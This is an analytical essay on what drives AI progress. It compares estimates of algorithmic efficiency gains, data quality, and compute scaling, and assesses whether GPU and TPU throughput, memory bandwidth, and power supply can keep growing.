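The compute figures are often guesses. For the largest closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, including 10²⁷·⁶ (about 4 × 10²⁷) FLOP for GPT-4.5. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out later. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute at the frontier would have grown about 600-fold instead of 5,000-fold. GPT-4.5 would also look less inefficient, because part of the −1.3 for the individual model may come from overestimating its compute. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without these estimates and still found that compute mattered most at the frontier.

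Small models have the opposite problem. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and then distilling the original into it. The figure of 10²¹·⁴ FLOP appears to cover only the distillation, so part of the 50-fold reduction comes from compute that Nvidia had already used on the larger model. In an older example from Epoch AI's newsletter, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of the model it was distilled from, with 3 per cent of the training compute.

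These estimates mostly leave out post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, and developers rarely publish how much compute the later stages take.

The estimates also depend on the choice of benchmark. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found a shared gain of 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the dependence on any one test by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. But a single number per model can't reflect specialisation. For example, Anthropic's models did better than the scale predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images.

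### Why Anson Ho's estimate runs from 2 to 50

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of language models, reached the 2026 guess of tenfold progress a year by personal judgement rather than from an equation. Tenfold progress a year implies a halving time of 3.6 months, and the range of 2 to 50 implies halving times from a year down to about two months.

The central estimate is higher than the 2024 study's roughly threefold rate, partly because Ho tried to account for post-training. Newer studies also tend to give higher figures. The Rosetta Stone data gave 6, 10 or 20 times a year, depending on the statistical method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found a median of 16 times a year and gave an overall guess of 20, with a range of 2 to 200. It measures how quickly later developers can match an existing ability with less compute, which may be easier than reaching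 a new one.

The range is so wide partly because a handful of models can determine the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair to a full year gives a compute-efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Ho discards such results as obviously unreliable, but less extreme distortions from the same noise are harder to spot. Ho also calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating for the 2024 estimate.

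Other researchers reach lower figures from much the same evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year. This figure combines four estimates ranging from 1.1 to 3.2, with the most weight given to the cost of running models.

Hardware's share of the growth in effective compute depends on which rate is right for algorithms and data, though less than one might expect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year and spending on compute by about 2.5 times. The table combines these two rates with different rates for algorithms and data, and uses logarithms to divide the growth among them.

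| Assumed yearly gain from algorithms and data | Share from cheaper compute | Share from spending | Share from algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (the low end of Ho's range) | 20% | 45% | 34% |
| 3 times (close to the 2024 study) | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 11% | 25% | 64% |
| 50 times (the high end of Ho's range) | 8% | 18% | 75% |

Across the whole range, cheaper compute contributes at most a fifth of the growth. The largest contributor is either spending or algorithms and data, depending on the rate, and the two are about equal at 2.5 times a year. Counting shorter number formats as an algorithmic gain would reduce the hardware share further.

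Like most of the studies behind it, the table does not account for gains that depend on scale. If a method's gain grows with compute, as in case B above, part of the gain in the last column would not have appeared without the extra compute. This is hard to test with data on published models, because developers almost never train an outdated design at a modern scale.

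## What retraining old designs on old and new data shows

A few researchers have trained old designs themselves. Their runs are tiny by current standards, but doing the training let the researchers vary the design, the data and the compute separately, which nobody can do with a collection of published models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models.

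### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation experiment removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time, usually with an older alternative. They then measured how much more training compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer part | Alternative | Gain from the newer part |
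|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each attention or feed-forward step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for correcting the weights | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GELU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two other schedules | Less than 1.05 |

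The gains also overlapped. A transformer with four parts changed back to their 2017 versions needed 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the separate results for each part gave 3.55 times. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, while the separate results multiplied to 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Old parts can work well together, so testing them one at a time in a modern design exaggerates what each replacement achieved.

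Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for inventions they could not test and reached a total gain of less than 100-fold for small models. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

### A gain that grows with compute

They then trained each design at a range of sizes on the same web text and fitted the loss L to the training compute C:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α).

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and α sets how quickly the rest falls.

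| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style parts | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

To find the transformer's gain, set its loss equal to that of an LSTM trained with compute C′:

39.7 × C′^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C^(−0.089),

so that

gain = C′/C = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.33.

The gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute because the two designs have different exponents. If the exponents were equal, C would cancel out of the formula and the gain would be constant. The table applies the formula to the 2017-style transformer.

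| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.72 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.77 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.14 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 2.73 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

The later improvements to the transformer barely changed the exponent. By the same calculation, the modern version is only about twice as efficient as the 2017-style one at 10²² FLOP.

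### Dividing compute between model size and data

The second scale-dependent gain comes from how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, and trained Chinchilla that way. Kaplan and colleagues got a different result partly because they used small models and left embedding parameters out of their count.

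Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake without training anything. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

For a budget of 10²² FLOP, the two rules give:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 41 billion | 40 billion | 2.23 |
| Chinchilla | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 2.14 |

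A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule could reach a loss of 2.23 with 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the gain is about 3.4-fold. The same formula gives a gain of 1.1-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 18-fold at 10²⁴. The mistake wasted almost no compute in small runs, which may be why nobody corrected it for two years.

### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues' revised paper of November 2026 combines the gains at the training compute that the trend among notable models had reached in 2023, about 10²² FLOP:

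352 (LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule) × 3.7 (Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

The factor of 2.6 is about the product of the gains from the modern parts (1.33) and mixtures of experts (2, from published estimates). On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain, with 72 per cent from the transformer and 16 per cent from the Chinchilla rule. Everything else accounts for 12 per cent. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only a sevenfold gain, or about 20 per cent of their total.

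Gundlach and colleagues reported larger totals in earlier versions, with 6,930-fold by 2023 in the conference abstract and 21,400-fold by 2025 in the first version. The revised figure is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) or many small inventions might explain the difference.

Growth in compute accounts for a little over a third of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so the 88 per cent should not be read as its share. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, only about twice AlexNet's training compute, the transformer was already 62 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplying by the 2.6-fold gain from everything else gives a total of about 160-fold at that scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* made a similar calculation from the first version's figures and got 155-fold. Growth in compute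 then raised the gain to 3,360-fold, a further factor of 21.

### Why the measured rate depends on the baseline

Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, invented nothing afterwards, and increased their training compute 4.2-fold each year. Their efficiency would grow by about 60 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, because 4.2^0.33 ≈ 1.6, but would not grow at all relative to a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a stated baseline. A high rate measured against an old design does not guarantee that today's methods are improving.

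Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, therefore considers Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time mostly an artefact of their method. One commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that the dataset includes many models from after 2018 with different dates and amounts of compute, so the regression should in principle find no progress if later models were no better at the same compute. The commenter concedes that date and compute rise together so closely in this data that the results are very noisy.

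### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s. In Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, Anson Ho largely accepts the argument about scale, even though it undercuts his own 2024 study. However, he objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

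The problem is worse for the LSTM. The largest one was trained with about 10¹⁷ FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. The bottom row of the table above gives the predicted performance of an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundred million times more.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the total over such a wide span of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 lies within that range.

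The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each size, found that a second layer made the results worse, and reduced one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 by turning off dropout. But they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings at each size might narrow the gap. The LSTM's error signal travelled back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use all 128 in a passage. Such short passages probably favoured the LSTM, though, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens.

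The adapted LSTM that Danieli and colleagues trained with about 7 billion parameters had slightly lower perplexity than their transformer. This seems at odds with a thousandfold gap, but the two results do not contradict each other, because the LSTM was heavily modified and placed inside a modern network. Together they suggest that much of the transformer's advantage over a plain one-layer LSTM may come from parts of the design other than attention.

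A better test would be feasible. Checking the 10¹⁸ row of the table would require training an LSTM with 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about 24 days even at 3 per cent utilisation.

The constant factor of two for mixtures of experts is probably too low for recent models. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage of mixtures of experts over ordinary "dense" networks grows with compute. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3 per cent of its experts at a time. They tested this by training such a model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture of experts did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360-fold to nearly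 12,000-fold, but developers did not yet have this design in 2023.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish compute-dependent advances, which bring their main benefit only in large runs, from compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, they estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixtures of experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which they class as compute-independent. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances supplied about 99 per cent of the cumulative gain.

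The estimate for the transformer is weak because it relies on the training compute figures in "Attention Is All You Need", which include any time the chips spent idle. The 50-fold figure also comes from comparing a single transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each. Multi-query attention, one of the methods they tested, makes all attention heads share one set of keys and values.

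| Change to the model | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (compute-dependent) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compute-dependent) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation (compute-independent) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding (compute-independent) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

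The two compute-dependent methods improved with model size, as predicted, but only from harmful to roughly neutral. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half their combined gain when the model doubled in size, so they also depended on scale, but in the opposite direction. The result for sparse attention in the larger model is also puzzling, because that model reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain above 1 by Sanderson and colleagues' definition. The experiment tested only two model sizes, so it illustrates the distinction between the two kinds of method but is weak evidence about large models.

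### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

Gundlach and colleagues used the same text throughout, so they could not measure the effect of better data. In September 2026, Patel and Han measured it by varying both the data and the recipe for building and training a model. They chose one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with a trained classifier.

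They trained all 49 combinations at 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and some at up to 10¹⁹. Because a model's loss depends on the text it learns from, they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, rather than on loss. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12.0-fold gain, and the same move for the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. This is close to the test Millidge proposed, and the result was what Millidge expected.

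These two gains overlap as well. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold gain over six years, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. A Shapley split attributes 72 per cent of the combined gain to data and 28 per cent to model recipes. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores need not multiply when converted into compute.

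Patel and Han argue that work on model design did matter, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, gradients can explode or vanish and memory can run out. Many inventions removed such obstacles, including mixtures of experts, FlashAttention and better placement of the normalisation steps. These problems rarely arise in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 50 million times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so tests at that scale understate the inventions' value.

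The gain from data might shrink in larger runs. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of the web and on five filtered versions of it. For a model with 15 million parameters, most filters helped however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

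This does not yet undermine Patel and Han's result. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on the same text many times. Mohri and colleagues predict that, for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could become the best choice starting at about 10³⁰ FLOP of training compute, roughly 2,000 times what Grok 4 used.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, scored much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests favored ordinary English prose. Patel and Han also left out expert-written and model-generated text, which Millidge considers important. Including it could increase the share of progress attributed to data.

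### What the estimates mix together

Byrnes, who has never trained a language model and says so, argues that "algorithmic progress" combines five different things:

- changes to the core learning method, which Byrnes puts at perhaps tenfold since 2018 on top of the transformer and the Chinchilla rule
- methods that make long texts practical
- optimisations for particular chips and training set-ups
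- better data
- changes that do not fit a measure of efficiency, such as learning to handle images

Optimisations for particular chips are easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60 to 40 per cent because the chips wait for one another. Engineers then bring it back to 60. The company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only more chips at the usual utilisation. Anyone who multiplied the company's figure by the growth in compute would count the same improvement twice. Gains from reduced precision can be counted twice in the same way.

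Byrnes suspects that this kind of double-counting inflates the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Another reply to the post supports part of the argument with utilisation figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025. Utilisation stayed between 30 and 55 per cent, which suggests that much of this engineering only offsets the difficulty of using more and faster chips.

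As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, a reduction of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (data) = 600.

On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 28 per cent of the total and data for 33 per cent. But Byrnes chose the last three factors to fit that total, so the example shows only that such a breakdown is possible.

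### Consequences for the three positions

The transformer's gain rose 21-fold as compute grew from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, so without that growth it would have been a smaller improvement. This supports the case for hardware, but most of the extra compute came from more chips and longer training. If faster chips supplied 39 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale, as they did over the 12 years that Dally's estimate covers, they account for only about a threefold rise in the gain.

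The retrained models also strengthen the case for algorithms and data, since the LSTM fell behind the transformer at equal numbers of operations and its slowness on GPUs therefore cannot be the only reason it lost. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, switching to the transformer already gave a far larger gain than all the later changes to it. But this also weakens the case, because most of the measured progress came from the transformer and a correction to a scaling rule, not from the steady stream of inventions that a halving time suggests. Among the gains since 2019, better data is the more likely source of steady improvement, at least in small models.

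The results best fit the view that the contributions of hardware and algorithms cannot be fully separated. If a method's gain depends on the amount of compute, part of the progress comes from the combination, and any way of dividing that part between the two is a convention. Josephson therefore calls hardware and algorithms complements. Hooker describes a different kind of dependence. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, so the gain they measured would be the same on a chip that ran LSTMs perfectly. That gain depends on how much arithmetic developers could use, and it is not evidence that another design would have won on a different kind of chip.

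## Whether arithmetic throughput can keep rising

If the best methods save more compute when developers have more of it, slower progress in chips would also slow progress in algorithms. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers, a Carnegie Mellon researcher known for methods that run language models using very few bits per number, argued that chips had already stopped improving in any way that mattered. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can.

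Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. In his account, chipmakers have since relied on features they can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, faster memory, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit. Any further change would trade speed against memory. Better connections between the chips in a rack would bring gains only until 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers accepts that bigger training runs give better models, but each further improvement of the same size takes several times more compute than the last. When chips were improving exponentially, developers could afford these improvements on budgets that grew slowly. Without better chips, budgets have to grow exponentially, and Dettmers expected that growth to become physically infeasible after one or perhaps two more years.

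The dates do not quite fit, since Nvidia's chips had 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. Epoch AI's measure, which excludes gains from shorter numbers, also shows performance per dollar rising 37-fold between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300. But most of that arithmetic comes from tensor cores. Ordinary FP32 throughput rose only fivefold from the V100 in 2017 to Blackwell Ultra in 2025, and prices also rose about fivefold if they grew at the 23 per cent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. Dettmers is therefore roughly right about chips without their special features. Further growth depends on whether engineers can keep adding to those features.

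### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, vice-president of kernels at Together AI, answered a week later with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI rents out GPUs and writes software to run models faster on them, so it has an interest in the view that software can get much more out of existing chips.

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the case that throughput can keep rising. Recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, used only about 20 per cent of peak throughput, and inference often used less than 10 per cent. Developers had barely begun to train at four-bit precision. Existing models had also been trained on old hardware, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest GPUs could do.

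Raising utilisation from 20 to 50 per cent would make training 2.5 times faster. That equals more than two and a half years of growth in throughput per chip at Epoch AI's rate, but only about seven months of growth in training compute. Developers can make this gain only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list.

The figure of 20 per cent also depends on the number format. On a chip whose FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, 20 per cent of the FP8 peak is the same speed as 40 per cent of the BF16 peak. This may be why Fu's figure is lower than the 30 to 55 per cent that others have reported for large runs. Multiplying the gains from better utilisation and shorter number formats would therefore count some of the headroom twice. Hu's fastest four-bit run, for example, ran twice as fast as BF16 training while using only 22 per cent of the FP4 peak.

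Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is even more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that designing the model, software and chip together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take between six and seven doublings that do not overlap.

### Nvidia's Rubin

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, went on sale in 2026. The table compares it with the GB200 version of Blackwell, without counting sparsity. Nvidia publishes the Rubin figures. The GB200 figures follow from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*, which puts Rubin's four-bit training throughput at 3.5 times Blackwell's. The costs, from Ibarra, Shan and Nishball's *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (2026), cover what an owner pays for the chip, electricity and data centre.

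| | GB200 | Rubin | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| FP8 (trillion FLOP/s) | 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| NVFP4 (trillion FLOP/s) | 10,000 | 35,000 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Cost per chip-hour | $1.84 | $3.57 | | |

GPUs are evidently still improving. Blackwell already had FP8 and FP4, so the 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell in those formats did not come from using fewer bits. Ibarra and colleagues attribute a factor of two to tensor cores that compute sums of products twice as long in the same time. The remaining factor of 1.75 is close to the 1.6-fold increase in transistor count that Tom's Hardware reports.

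The evidence supports Dettmers's claim much better for BF16. Rubin costs almost twice as much per hour as the GB200, so a dollar buys about a fifth less BF16 arithmetic on Rubin. The new chip makes arithmetic cheaper only for developers who can train in eight bits or fewer.

Nvidia advertised a larger gain for Rubin, five times Blackwell's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. But Rubin's figure of 50,000 trillion operations per second includes multiplications that the chip skips, while the 10,000 trillion for the Blackwell-based GB200 does not. Counting skipped multiplications for both reduces the factor to 2.5.

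The first measurements come from CoreWeave, a cloud company, and Ibarra and colleagues have not verified them. Compared with a GB200 on current software, Rubin cut the cost of generating text by a factor of about 1.5 at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and by a factor of three at 200. Nvidia's headline figure of ten times more text per megawatt uses a GB200 running 2025 software as the baseline.

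Rubin also has two new features of the kind that Dettmers thought had run out. One applies two-in-four sparsity to activations while the model runs, so developers don't have to prune and retrain the model. Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy. Ibarra and colleagues say nobody used the earlier version, which applied sparsity to weights.

The other feature stores each weight as a three-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values shared by a block of 512 weights. Each weight takes 3.125 bits, including its share of the table, so the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would shrink from about 1,490 billion bytes in MXFP4 to 1,090 billion. But the chip looks up the values and then multiplies them in FP8, at half the speed of FP4. Dettmers predicted this trade-off between memory and speed.

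Fu's point about the delay between chips and models still applies. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that at the start of December Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, each with 72 Rubin chips. Running in BF16 at 40 per cent utilisation, one month's shipments could repeat Grok 4's training in about 50 days. Probably few of the models released in 2026 were trained on these chips, so it is too early to judge what Rubin makes possible from those models.

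Dettmers had also suggested that AI progress was reaching a plateau, but progress sped up. This is weak evidence about chips, because METR attributes most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic to AI's help with research.

### Google's eighth-generation TPUs

Google introduced separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i) in April 2026. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives 121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a cluster of 9,600 training chips, or about 12,600 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The cluster figure is nearly three times that of the previous generation, Ironwood, but it is for FP4. If Google's comparison uses Ironwood's FP8 peak, shorter numbers account for a factor of two and all other changes for a factor of about 1.5.

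Ironwood's gain seems to have had similar sources. XPU.pub estimates that its matrix unit was four times as large as that of the earlier TPU v5p, and that switching from BF16 to FP8 gave another factor of four. Together these would have made Ironwood 16 times as fast, but Google apparently lowered the clock from 1.75 to 1.1 GHz, so the estimated gain was tenfold.

### Energy per operation

Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per chip, including cooling and networking. At the chip's BF16 peak, the energy per operation is

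2,500 ÷ (4 × 10¹⁵) joules ≈ 0.6 pJ.

In FP8 it is 0.14 pJ and in FP4 0.07 pJ. Real programs run below the peak and use more energy per operation.

The main sources of past savings can provide little more. By Dally's figures, overhead is down to 21 per cent of a tensor-core instruction's energy, so removing the rest would cut energy use by at most a factor of 1.3. Using numbers much shorter than four bits would reduce quality by more than the time saved is worth. Better manufacturing gave Nvidia only a threefold gain in 12 years, or about 10 per cent a year.

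Engineers can still find savings elsewhere. Google reports that its new chips deliver up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt, and ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) attributes the 8t's gain to efficient mixed-precision training. AI models also helped Google reduce the chip's power use.

### Moving the data

Dettmers's physical argument is mainly about memory. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to cross the chip. A memory with four times the capacity takes up about four times the area, so its far corner is twice as far away. This is why a processor's large caches are slower than its small ones, even though they use the same technology. Dettmers says a chip that did 10¹⁹ operations per second would be easy to build, but no memory could supply it with data.

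Rubin must reuse each number it reads from memory more than earlier chips did. To run at its FP8 peak, it has to do 17,500 TFLOP/s ÷ 19.2 TB/s ≈ 911 FLOP for every byte it reads. An FP8 weight takes up one byte and is used in two operations per token, so each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer needs about 456 tokens at a time, compared with 156 on an A100 in BF16. For Kimi K3, this raises the required batch from about 8,700 tokens on the A100 to 25,500 on Rubin. Using FP4 does not change the required batch, because it halves the bytes per weight and doubles the arithmetic speed.

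Operations other than matrix multiplication can also limit a network's speed. Attention uses exponentials to turn scores into weights, and Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* notes that computing these exponentials can hold up the faster tensor cores. Nvidia therefore quadrupled the speed at which Rubin computes 16-bit exponentials.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, Google's 8t training chip has 11.5 per cent less memory bandwidth than its predecessor, Ironwood, because Google chose a slower type of memory that is cheaper and easier to manufacture. Training can tolerate lower bandwidth better than text generation can. The inference chip has eight stacks of memory instead of six, and 384 megabytes of memory on the chip itself, three times as much as before.

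### Memory supply

These chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Each Rubin needs eight stacks, so 1,000 racks a month, at 72 Rubins per rack, require 576,000 stacks.

HBM shortages are already changing chip designs. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra, its next chip, that had much less memory because HBM was scarce. A month later, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from stacks of 12 memory chips to eight. With less memory on each GPU, a developer would need more GPUs to hold the same model, whatever their arithmetic throughput.

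Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) found that Nvidia had lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth from the planned 22 trillion bytes per second to 19.2 trillion without announcing it. The connection between chips became 17 per cent slower, while the advertised FP4 throughput stayed the same. Nvidia has not said whether the shortage was the reason. Dettmers had named better HBM as one of the few improvements still to come, and argued that even a superintelligent AI could not speed up its development.

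### Electric power

Vahdat describes power and the supply of chips as binding constraints on data centres. Nvidia ships 72,000 Rubin chips a month. At 2,500 watts each, a month's shipments need 180 megawatts, and a year's shipments at the present rate would need 2.2 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis expects data centres to add 50 gigawatts in 2027, so these chips would use only a small part of the new capacity, but shipments are growing and other chips need power too. SemiAnalysis is less sure about 2028, partly because of a freeze on permits in Texas.

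Electricity supply will become a harder limit if current growth continues. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency doubles every two years, the electricity needed by each year's new chips still grows about 1.8-fold a year. That need would rise from 50 gigawatts in 2027 to about 860 gigawatts for the chips new in 2032 alone. Long before then, either efficiency would have to improve faster or purchases would have to grow more slowly.

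### Forecasts that multiply growth rates

Many forecasts assume that none of these limits will matter soon. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies three yearly growth factors into one rate for effective compute:

1.5 (compute per dollar) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25.

The report rounds this down to ten a year, which gives a factor of 10 billion over a decade. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three factors to compare leading developers with those on a fixed budget. Leading developers benefit from all three, while the others benefit only from better chips and algorithms.

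Multiplying the rates is a fine way to describe past progress, but using the result as a forecast assumes that one rate can change without affecting the others. Fogelson and Gundlach, who both worked on that comparison, had found that the transformer's advantage grows with training compute, so algorithmic gains may shrink when compute grows more slowly.

If compute per dollar took twice as long to double, its yearly growth factor would fall from 1.5 to √1.5 ≈ 1.22. If algorithms were unaffected, effective compute would then grow about 9.2-fold a year (1.22 × 2.5 × 3) instead of 11.25-fold.

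Suppose the algorithmic gain grows as C^s, where C is training compute. At the old rates, compute grows 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75-fold a year. With the transformer's s of 0.33, this growth multiplies the gain by 3.75^0.33 ≈ 1.55 a year, and advances that don't depend on compute supply the remaining factor of 1.94. With slower chips, compute grows 3.06-fold a year, so the algorithmic gain falls from 3-fold to 3.06^0.33 × 1.94 ≈ 2.8-fold a year. In the extreme case where the whole threefold gain depends on compute, s is 0.83 and the gain falls to 2.5-fold a year.

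| How algorithmic gains depend on compute | Past rates continue | Chip gains halve | Chips improve as before but spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11.3 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Partly (s = 0.33) | 11.3 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Entirely (s = 0.83) | 11.3 | 7.8 | 2.1 |

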